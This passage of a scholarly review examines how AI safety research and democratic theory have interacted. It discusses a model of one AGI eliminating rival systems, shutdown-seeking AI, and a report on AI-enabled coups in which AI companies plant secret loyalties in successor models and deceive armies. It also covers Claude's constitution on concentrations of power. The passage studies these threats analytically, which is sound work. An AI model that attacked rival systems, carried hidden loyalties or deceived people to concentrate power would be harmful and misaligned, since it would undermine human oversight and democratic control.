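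Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start with a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do. They tentatively conclude that several systems would be safer than one.

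The conclusion depends on the chances being independent. If each of 20 systems has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But if companies all use the same training method, it could fail in every system at once, and the probability would still be 10 percent. Even one aligned system among 20 superintelligences may not be enough for humans to survive.

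Most of the paper is a model of whether the first AGI can eliminate its rivals. *Attack time* is how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, *defence time* is how long the second system needs to prepare a defence, and *lag* is how far behind the second system starts. In the simplest version, a single system wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the second system is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and both survive. If it is 25 days behind, its defence is ready on day 35, which is too late. The second system therefore survives only if preparing a defence is faster than preparing an attack by more than the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the chance of a single winner depends heavily on the assumptions. It is at least 92 percent if the lag is probably months and an attack takes days, but other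 inputs bring it down to 0.3 percent. They have no data for choosing between these assumptions.

A later version lets the leader decide whether to attack. If the leader values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50 (invented numbers), attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 20 percent. If retaliation reduces the value of a failed attack to zero, the chance has to be above 60 percent. This is ordinary deterrence, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are fairly confident that making failed attacks worse for the attacker would help.

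They also recommend keeping each AGI unsure whether it is ahead, since a system that might be behind has more reason to defend itself. Political scientists, by contrast, often say that wars are less likely when each side knows how strong the other is. The recommendation differs because it assumes that the AGIs won't bargain. War destroys things both sides want, so rational rivals should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. The political scientist James Fearon identified conditions under which they may fight anyway, such as when they have reason to bluff about their strength or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would hold. If the weaker AGI made concessions, the stronger one could accept them and attack later.

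That worry is reasonable, but AI systems may not be as bad as governments at making credible promises. They might be able to inspect one another's code, for instance. The model also allows only one round of conflict, whereas Patell's more hopeful argument in Vancouver relied on the prospect of further rounds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge both simplifications and note that bargaining would tend to favour the survival of several systems. They also concede that a single winner might be the better gamble if the surviving systems fought a long war, because people could die as bystanders.

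The paper bears on the question Lazar left open, whether decentralised AI can be safe. It gives a safety argument for having several powerful systems. But encouraging more AGI projects would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building AGI at all, or to detect and disable a dangerous system, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that doing so would be safer overall.

They treat politics as international relations, with AI systems in place of states. People appear as beneficiaries or casualties, and "aligned" means aligned with humanity, as if humanity had one set of values. If two of the 20 systems served rival governments, the people who built each one might consider it aligned while everyone else considered it a threat. A democratic theorist would have asked who the systems were accountable to.

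### A dispute about what counts as new

*CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* collects drafts that the fellows shared on the AI Alignment Forum for comments. In a comment under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft, the person who posted the series says they had to ask permission to share other people's work.

The most revealing argument was about a draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), which proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would block a system's access to its off switch until it had done something useful. For example, they might lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. If the system secretly learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of attacking anyone.

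One commenter thought someone had suggested this before but couldn't remember who. Another agreed, pointing to the draft's citations, and saw nothing new or good in it. Goldstein replied that the 2015 paper they cited had considered such systems only briefly before dismissing them, and asked for other examples. The commenter said he hadn't kept track of any because the idea wasn't useful. A third participant remembered many earlier discussions, but they were scattered across ten years of comment threads.

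A philosopher at the Center who had written another paper with Goldstein found this unacceptable. He said that when he reviews a paper for a journal and suspects that the idea is old, he considers it his job to find where it was first published. If he can't, he drops the objection. Private conversations don't count, because other researchers can't read or cite them.

Regular forum participants considered an idea old if they had already discussed it, while the philosophers considered it old only if someone had published it. Newcomers can't check discussions that are preserved mainly in other people's memories, but a journal that looks only at published work may credit an author with an idea that a whole community considered and rejected years earlier. In this case both sides were partly right, because the basic idea was in print by 2015 but nobody produced an earlier detailed defence of it.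 *Philosophical Studies* published the finished paper in 2024.

The quarrel over novelty distracted from better objections in the same discussion. One was that an AI system whose goal is to be shut down might do something terrible to make people shut it down. Another was that "itself" has no clear meaning when a system runs as thousands of copies. Goldstein and Robinson had discussed manipulation in their draft, and Goldstein answered some of the technical points. The philosopher who had complained about the missing sources later said that some of the other criticisms were valuable.

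### Fellowships since 2024

In the comments on *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety*, the organisers said they would be excited to run the programme again if the first year went well. As of July 2026, the Center's website showed only the 2023 fellows.

The Future Impact Group (FIG) offers a smaller fellowship. FIG's *Our Fellowship* describes a remote 12-week programme in which people spend five to ten hours a week on an experienced researcher's project. In spring 2025 the supervisors included Thornley, Hendrycks, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. Gabriel and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation proposed the project nearest to political theory, "Agentic Inequality". They wanted to know what happens if some people have more or stronger AI agents than others and can use them to out-negotiate or exploit everyone else. They asked for a background in philosophy, economics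 or politics, so a political theorist without a philosophy degree could apply. FIG published its list of projects to attract applicants, and the list doesn't name the fellows chosen.

Philosophers have also started their own programmes. Henke's *VISITING FELLOWSHIP* (2025) invited applications for a six-week stay at London's Institute of Philosophy, but it doesn't record who came or what they wrote. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists names and projects. One fellow, Chris Leong, was arguing for AI advisers that are wise as well as capable, but he was already a long-standing member of the AI safety community.

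Larger fellowships, such as PIBBSS, MATS and GovAI's, may have admitted political theorists since 2024. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* (2023) says that its fellows came from a variety of disciplines. It is unclear whether any later group included someone who works on democracy and, if so, what that person produced.

### Why democratic theory gained less

The 2023 fellowship probably changed what some philosophers study. Thornley wrote his doctorate on the moral importance of future generations, and two years after the fellowship he was supervising projects on how to design controllable agents. Kirk-Giannini has continued to work on safety with other former fellows. But Rutgers University reports that he had turned part of his research towards AI and ethics as a graduate student, so the fellowship doesn't fully explain his interest. The fellowship also selected people who wanted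 to spend seven months on the subject, at a time when ChatGPT was making it more popular.

The special issue included work by philosophers outside the group. Digitale Bibliotheek, a Dutch library catalogue, lists 22 items in it, including David Thorstad's argument against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself and a paper by Gabriel on alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. Gabriel's paper is political philosophy, but he was already working on the subject at Google DeepMind.

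Other branches of philosophy had several advantages over democratic theory. The simplest was eligibility. Many democratic theorists have doctorates in political science, and the Center wanted doctorates in philosophy. Its 13 guest speakers included experts on ethics, decision theory and machine learning, but nobody known mainly for work on democracy. (One of them, David Krueger, later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".)

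The kind of problem mattered too, because decision theorists study how an agent with certain preferences should choose, and safety researchers were trying to build such an agent. A theorem about preferences could therefore become a design proposal, but an engineer can't work out what to build from a theory of who has the right to rule. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the areas where philosophers can contribute most to safety. The four they name are all ways of making or checking an AI system: ethical AI, the supervision of very capable systems, interpretability and corrigibility (making systems that accept correction).

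Still, the Center was open to work on politics. In its advertisement, it suggested asking whether AI should be aligned with "social processes" and what the advantages of decentralised AI might be. The fellows mostly chose other questions, perhaps because they had only seven months and it was safer to use the skills they already had.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents, which store their goals and plans in ordinary language, would be easier to align and therefore safer. Inchul Yum raised a political objection, that easy alignment would also help malevolent people build systems that serve their purposes. Kirk-Giannini answered in "Is Alignment Unsafe?" (2024), which PhilArchive lists in the journal *Philosophy and Technology*. A year later, Lazar and Cuéllar raised nearly the same problem about autocrats and obedient agents. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*,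 a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy institute at Oxford, also calls for work on dictatorships that use AI to last longer. It lists them among possible catastrophes, so a philosopher who followed it would begin with how likely such a regime is and how much harm it would do.

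## What changed in each field's research

The table compares the nine main exchanges. The column on later changes includes only questions, methods and lasting collaborations that were new to the people who took them up.

| Exchange | Convener | Funder | Joint or parallel writing | Direct reply | Later change in research | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford workshop and MINT Lab | Two Stanford centres and the lab | The Stanford centres; later, donors inside and outside AI safety | Joint papers by Lazar and computer scientists | Questions from the audience | The lab took up catastrophic risk and began testing models | Whether counting people's interests is enough without giving them a say |
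| IWORD | Schneier and colleagues | Harvard centres, the Ford and Knight Foundations, later Google DeepMind | Mostly single-author essays | Discussion only | None documented | Ten-minute talks and very few safety researchers |
| *Journal of Democracy* | The journal | The journal | Parallel essays | None | None documented | Whether the danger of rogue AI justifies central control |
| Knight series | Lazar and the Knight Institute | The institute, with Columbia | Both | Comments on drafts; later, a published comment and reply on contractualism | A design for a power index; tests of contractualist reasoning in models | Whether a simulated agreement can replace consent |
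| "AI as Normal Technology" and *AI 2027* | The authors, after a workshop in Washington | The Knight Institute, for the first essay | A joint statement | Yes, from both sides | Narayanan and Kapoor turned to the medium-term future | How fast AI will change society |
| Company experiments | Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project and Google DeepMind | Mainly the companies | Parallel | Criticism from Farrell and Han, with no published answer so far | A proposal to let people correct predictions of their votes | The companies kept the final decision |
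| Post-AGI workshops | Duvenaud, Kulveit and colleagues | The Schwartz Reisman Institute, for Vancouver | Mostly parallel | Patell answered MacInnes | None documented | The organisers did not ask who has the right to rule |
| Paris and Seoul workshops | The Meaning Alignment Institute; the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute | The Future of Life Institute, for Seoul | A joint paper before the Paris meeting | Planned for the Paris proposals | A chart of institutions to design | Who may adopt a design |
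| Philosophy fellowship | The Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | Joint papers, mostly among philosophers | Forum comments and journal replies | Several philosophers now work on safety | Hardly any fellow chose a question about political power |

Only Narayanan and Kapoor's exchange with the *AI 2027* team went from published criticism to a jointly written statement, and none of the statement's authors was a democratic theorist. Some of the better collaborations brought one field's concerns to another field's venues. In June 2025 Kapoor, Lazar and the legal scholar Noam Kolt published "Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents". According to MINT Lab, the paper argues that agents controlled by dominant platforms would deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. It appeared at ICML, which brought a political philosopher's worry about platforms to machine-learning researchers.

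The table covers only people who took part in the joint work. If political theory has influenced AI safety more widely, its influence should also appear in the work of safety researchers who mostly did not take part.

### Safety research on seizing power

In 2023 the safety researcher Tom Davidson warned in the *Journal of Democracy* about AI systems that pursue their own objectives. By 2025 he was studying how people might use obedient AI to seize a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group, or even one person, could do this in an established democracy. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and can also control robots that replace soldiers.

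Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from rulers' dependence on other people, which AI could weaken in three ways.

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law.
- The head of an AI company could order its automated researchers to give the next generation of systems a secret loyalty to him. Those systems would build the same loyalty into their successors, until an army bought some of them.
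- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

In a rough calculation, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end, but even a million copies that worked at expert level without rest and all obeyed one person would be a new kind of political resource.

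They think the danger exists whether or not researchers solve alignment. If researchers solve it, someone could align AI with his own goals. If they fail without noticing, a plotter might still hold power for a while before his AI systems took it from him.

Their remedies are both technical and political. They want developers to train AI to follow the law, let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. More speculatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising.

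Davidson and colleagues then take up a problem familiar to legal philosophers, which is who decides what a rule means in an unclear case. AI systems could defer to a committee, much as officials defer to a court, but if they deferred completely, the committee could stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that courts don't have this power today, because the army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed to be the government. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1961 that a legal system exists only if its officials share standards for recognising what counts as law. If AI systems replaced most of the officials, whoever trained them would choose those standards. Davidson and colleagues' most confident advice is to test the rules in advance on an enormous number of strange cases, which would reveal many bad rules but wouldn't determine who should write them.

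Rose Hadshar, one of the three, also wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing a career. The organisation, whose advice many newcomers to AI safety follow, gives the problem its highest priority rating. When she wrote, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public round of grants, worth $4 million. She still advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, since a clumsy effort could backfire. For example, giving a government more control over AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official.

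Besides the coup scenarios, Hadshar describes two slower routes to concentrated power. The first is wealth, which AI makes easier to turn into labour. A billionaire who wants a million workers has to find, train and persuade them, but one with enough computing power could copy an AI system instead. The second is damage to people's ability to understand what is happening, for instance through AI advisers that favour the companies that built them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described an America that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems choose the candidates, voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Much of this overlaps with Lazar and Pascal's concerns.

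### What political scientists contributed

Davidson and the coup report's two other authors are not known as political scientists, but they thank at least three political scientists among the 38 people they name for comments. Erica De Bruin and Taeko Hiroi have published research on coups. Robert Kaufman is almost certainly the Rutgers scholar who wrote a book on democratic backsliding with Stephan Haggard, which Hadshar cites in work for 80,000 Hours. The report lists all 38 people together, so readers can't tell which comments changed the argument. Lazar and Cuéllar's footnote to Aziz Huq is better evidence of influence because it identifies the objection they were answering.

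Hadshar draws substantially on political science in her guide. She takes examples of very small coups from De Bruin, such as one by 60 soldiers in Dahomey in 1967 and one by ten in Ghana in 1981. She explains them with Naunihal Singh's theory that a coup is a coordination game, in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose ten army units each want to be on the winning side. They will defend the president if they expect him to survive and stand aside if they expect the plotters to win, so whichever outcome they expect is the one that happens. Their weapons and loyalties are the same in both cases, so plotters can succeed by controlling what the units believe.

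This changes the argument about AI, because a plotter would need only enough machines to convince an army that resistance was hopeless, not enough to defeat it. An AI system that was good at deception could help convince them. But the theory also suggests a defence, since a machine that followed the law regardless of who seemed to be winning would be harder to bluff than an officer worried about his career.

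De Bruin's research is relevant to one of Davidson and colleagues' main recommendations. Rulers who fear a coup often divide their armed forces so that one part can stop another. De Bruin found that this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but setting up a rival force can provoke an attempt and make it more likely to escalate into civil war. Dividing autonomous weapons among several commanders or suppliers could involve the same trade-off. A political scientist and a safety researcher could study this together, and their findings might change how governments buy weapons.

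Some safety researchers now also cite older theories about why democracies arise and last, by Barrington Moore, Seymour Martin Lipset, Robert Dahl, and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. These theories have different implications for AI, so researchers who cite more than one have to explain which applies. Lipset observed that rich countries are more likely to be stable democracies, which suggests that an AI boom might help democracy last. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites conceded democracy largely because they feared revolution. If AI made a country rich but also made revolution impossible, then under their theory its elites would have much less reason to keep sharing power.

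In other cases, researchers mostly borrow terms. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, uses Max Weber's definition of power as the ability to carry out one's will despite resistance. Its concept of extreme power concentration has three parts: AI gives a few people power, they use it to disempower most others, and the result becomes too entrenched to reverse. Weber's definition has little effect on this concept, because most other definitions of power would produce the same three parts.

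Philip Pettit's work would have made more difference to Stead and Hobbs's definition. They write that power has to be exercised before it causes harm. Pettit holds that a person with a master is unfree even if the master is kind and never interferes. On his view, a company that could overrule a government at any time would wrong that government's citizens even if it never did so. Stead and Hobbs want a definition that helps people assess risks, and things that happen are easier to assess than things that merely could, but they would still have to defend that choice against Pettit. They thank four people for comments, including Hadshar, and none of the four is known as a democratic theorist.

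### Concentration of power in Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model Claude on 21 January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues report in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it runs to 84 pages and is written mainly for Claude. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, though the model may not always live up to it.

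Lawfare reports that Anthropic tells Claude to protect democratic institutions and resist "problematic concentrations of power". The reasoning is close to that of Davidson and colleagues. Because AI could replace the people whose cooperation a usurper used to need, Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those people and refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether elections, courts or a free press can hold the power-holder to account, and whether the power is used openly.

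These are questions about procedure, so Anthropic isn't treating good results as sufficient. They correspond fairly well to what Lazar calls the "how" of power. Anthropic pays less attention to his question about *who* may hold it. It lists building better products, along with winning elections, as a fair way to gain power. Lazar and Pascal would object that a company that built AGI this way would have transformed everyone's life without asking them. Anthropic depends on selling its products, so it is unlikely to adopt their view in its own constitution.

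The protection also has practical limits. Mor and colleagues note that the document covers Anthropic's mainline, general-purpose models. It wouldn't necessarily govern a specialised model built for an army, where Davidson and colleagues think the danger is greatest. Lawfare's commentator complains that Anthropic lists conflicting values and leaves Claude to weigh them, and that the values are those of rich Western democracies. Anthropic can also rewrite the text whenever it likes, and, as with its experiment in public input, nobody else can enforce the limit it has accepted.

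Political theorists seem to have had no documented influence on these passages, but the link to safety research is easier to trace. In the coup report, Davidson and colleagues thank Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, two of the constitution's named authors, for comments. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy and gave the opening keynote at the Vancouver workshop, but he is a safety researcher rather than a democratic theorist. This overlap doesn't prove that the report shaped the constitution, since the idea that tyrants need cooperation is much older than either document.

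One theorist, Lorenzo Manuali, published "On Claude's New Constitution" the same month the constitution came out. He studies philosophy and political science and had written with Lazar about language models and democracy. MINT Lab, where he is a visiting student, describes the piece as an analysis of the constitution's normative foundations and implications. It appeared after the constitution, so it can't have influenced that version. If Anthropic adopted one of his points in a revision and credited him, that would be the kind of evidence of influence that has been missing so far.

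### What people who work on democracy think of advanced AI

Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, give the most detailed recent picture of people on the democracy side. They interviewed 40 funders, researchers, advocates, technologists and policy experts in the summer and autumn of 2025. The Packard Foundation, which employs two of the three, commissioned the interviews. They list the interviewees' names but quote them anonymously.

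Fewer than 10 percent of interviewees, at most three people, said they prioritised superintelligent or "runaway" AI. Most worried about the decisions that governments, companies and individuals already hand over to much weaker systems. Concentrated corporate power came up in nearly every part of the discussion. Few interviewees raised national security or effects on jobs without prompting. It is surprising that jobs came up so rarely, since the loss of people's economic leverage is central to "Gradual Disempowerment".

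One interviewee described a "missing middle". In this person's view, those who expect AI to have huge effects work on existential risk, while those who think about democracy or labour markets mostly don't expect it to matter that much. Another complained that people who try to imagine superhuman AI "fight the hypothetical" by picturing a slightly better ChatGPT.

Shevin and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could bring the two sides together, because people on both want more corporate accountability and better testing. Several interviewees also rejected the idea that present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. They said the difference may seem abstract to a community that loses its jobs and political voice to AI.

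These results apply to democratic theory only to a limited extent. Only three of the 40 people are listed with a university as their employer: the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, the law professor Spencer Overton, and Sarah Hubbard of the Allen Lab. Many of the others work for foundations or advocacy groups. The authors acknowledge that their sample leans heavily towards funders who care about nearer-term risks, so the 10 percent figure partly reflects whom they chose to interview. They also note that AI agents improved rapidly after the interviews, so some answers might be different now.

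The community is small enough that at least five of the 40 people listed had also taken part in the venues compared above: Overton, Hubbard, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Aviv Ovadya and Divya Siddarth. A funder told the interviewers that academics had not yet agreed on definitions and methods that would let them have one conversation about AI instead of several. Most interviewees wanted more in-person meetings, but one warned that the community "often mistakes convening for influence and expertise for agency".

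Signs of change are clearer among political philosophers close to the organisers. Tim Dubber, a doctoral student in philosophy and political science at the MINT Lab, wrote a 2025 paper with Lazar on military AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. They argue that such agents could lead to catastrophe and propose political, legal and technical countermeasures. Iman Ferestade, another doctoral student at the lab, won a place in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, with a mentor at Google DeepMind. But his fields are philosophy and engineering, and both students work in a lab that had already turned towards AI safety.

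Outside that circle, the political philosopher Mathias Risse asked in *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023) whether superintelligent machines could have moral status and belong to a political community. The book came out before most of the exchanges in the table, so those can't explain his interest. One example can't show what a whole field is doing, though. Roytburg and Miller counted collaborations across thousands of conference papers, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for political theory journals. Such a count would need to separate articles about advanced AI from those about existing algorithms. Lazar's "Governing the Algorithmic City" (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, January 2025), for example, is about how computing has already changed political life.

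On present evidence, safety researchers have changed their questions more than democratic theorists have. Safety researchers began studying the concentration of power as a subject of its own, and some asked political scientists for help. The evidence of a similar change among democratic theorists comes mainly from people who already worked with Lazar.

### How fast AI will change society

*AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform society within years of automating its own research. Davidson and colleagues think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual adoption. Most of the people Shevin and colleagues interviewed prioritized the effects of much weaker systems.

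The disagreement matters for democracy because faster growth would leave voters less time to respond. Hadshar discusses the possibility that one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, which she thinks would require it to start with more than half of world output. No country today has much more than a quarter. To use made-up figures, a country that started with 60 percent and grew by 30 percent a year while the others grew by 3 percent would have 99 percent of world output after 18 years. If it grew by 10 percent a year, this would take about 64 years. Americans would have four or five presidential elections in which to respond in the first case and 16 in the second.

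Evidence can settle this disagreement, but perhaps only after governments have had to act. People who refuse to consider the hypothetical have a different problem, because they can ask what would follow if AI became superhuman without believing that it will. Philosophers often reason about unlikely cases, as Lazar and Pascal did when they supposed that alignment would succeed.

### Whether good outcomes can replace rightful procedure

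Kulveit and colleagues value democracy mainly because it makes governments responsive, a view close to Richard Arneson's. Lazar, Pascal and Gabriel think people also have a claim to authorise or consent to the power that governs them.

The newer safety research doesn't fall wholly on either side. Davidson and colleagues call a coup "wholly illegitimate" and object to it before they discuss its consequences. In her guide, Hadshar writes that justice and political empowerment are valuable in themselves from some perspectives, but that from others there would be nothing to complain about under a benevolent dictator who could permanently guarantee people's welfare. She was less neutral in her interview, where she said that even a generous welfare state without proper representation would be much worse than what people could have had.

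Davidson and colleagues also borrow Rawls's veil of ignorance, arguing that behind it even the most powerful leaders would support protections against coups. Rawls used the veil to work out what is just, but in their version real leaders would support these protections to protect themselves, because they can't be sure who will win. People who disagree about legitimacy could therefore still reach an agreement. That agreement would weaken as soon as somebody became confident of winning, so governments would need to act early.

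No experiment could show whether people are entitled to a say, but historical evidence on how rulers treat people when nobody can remove them could narrow the disagreement in practice. If such rulers usually treat people badly, the disagreement would matter only for a human or artificial ruler who was reliably benevolent.

### Whether politics is a search for agreement or a contest

Tessler and colleagues, Levine and colleagues, and the Meaning Alignment Institute build tools for finding what people can agree on. Farrell and Han think democracy depends on organised groups that compete, bargain and sometimes lose. Safety researchers may find the first approach more natural because engineers can train a model on a statement that everyone accepts, but not on a continuing conflict.

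The people Shevin and colleagues interviewed were divided in the same way. Some hoped to build coalitions that included technology companies or their employees. One doubted that this was still possible, saying that "we might be at war" and that the AI companies had picked their side. Others asked funders to stop pushing organisations towards a common position, because they thought this pressure led to groupthink.

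Part of this can be tested by comparing how long AI-mediated agreements and negotiated settlements last. The results wouldn't determine how much conflict a healthy democracy should have. If agreements lasted because a mediator had persuaded the weaker party to expect less, Farrell and Han would count that as a failure.

### Whether existing institutions will last long enough to matter

Lazar and Cuéllar want to repair courts, parliaments and public media before building anything more ambitious. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on existing institutions to carry out their strategy of resilience. Kulveit and colleagues regard most limits on AI as stopgaps, and the Meaning Alignment Institute is looking for new institutions. One person in the Packard interviews predicted that "essentially every institution that predates AI will cease to exist" over roughly the next 20 years. Another had spent years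 fighting for incremental reforms but now considered them pointless and wanted a fundamentally different model.

It may be better to test whether an institution can still overrule powerful people who don't want to comply than whether it survives. The Roman Senate continued to meet for centuries under the emperors, but it no longer decided who ruled. Hadshar describes a similar America, with both elections and oligarchs. Researchers could track how often governments and AI companies obey court rulings that seriously harm their interests, or whether a change of government leads to a change in AI policy.

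A decline in those measures would support the people who want new institutions, and steady results would support those who want repairs. But good results in ordinary years would be only moderately reassuring, because an institution can keep its power until a crisis and then lose it suddenly, as many parliaments have in coups.
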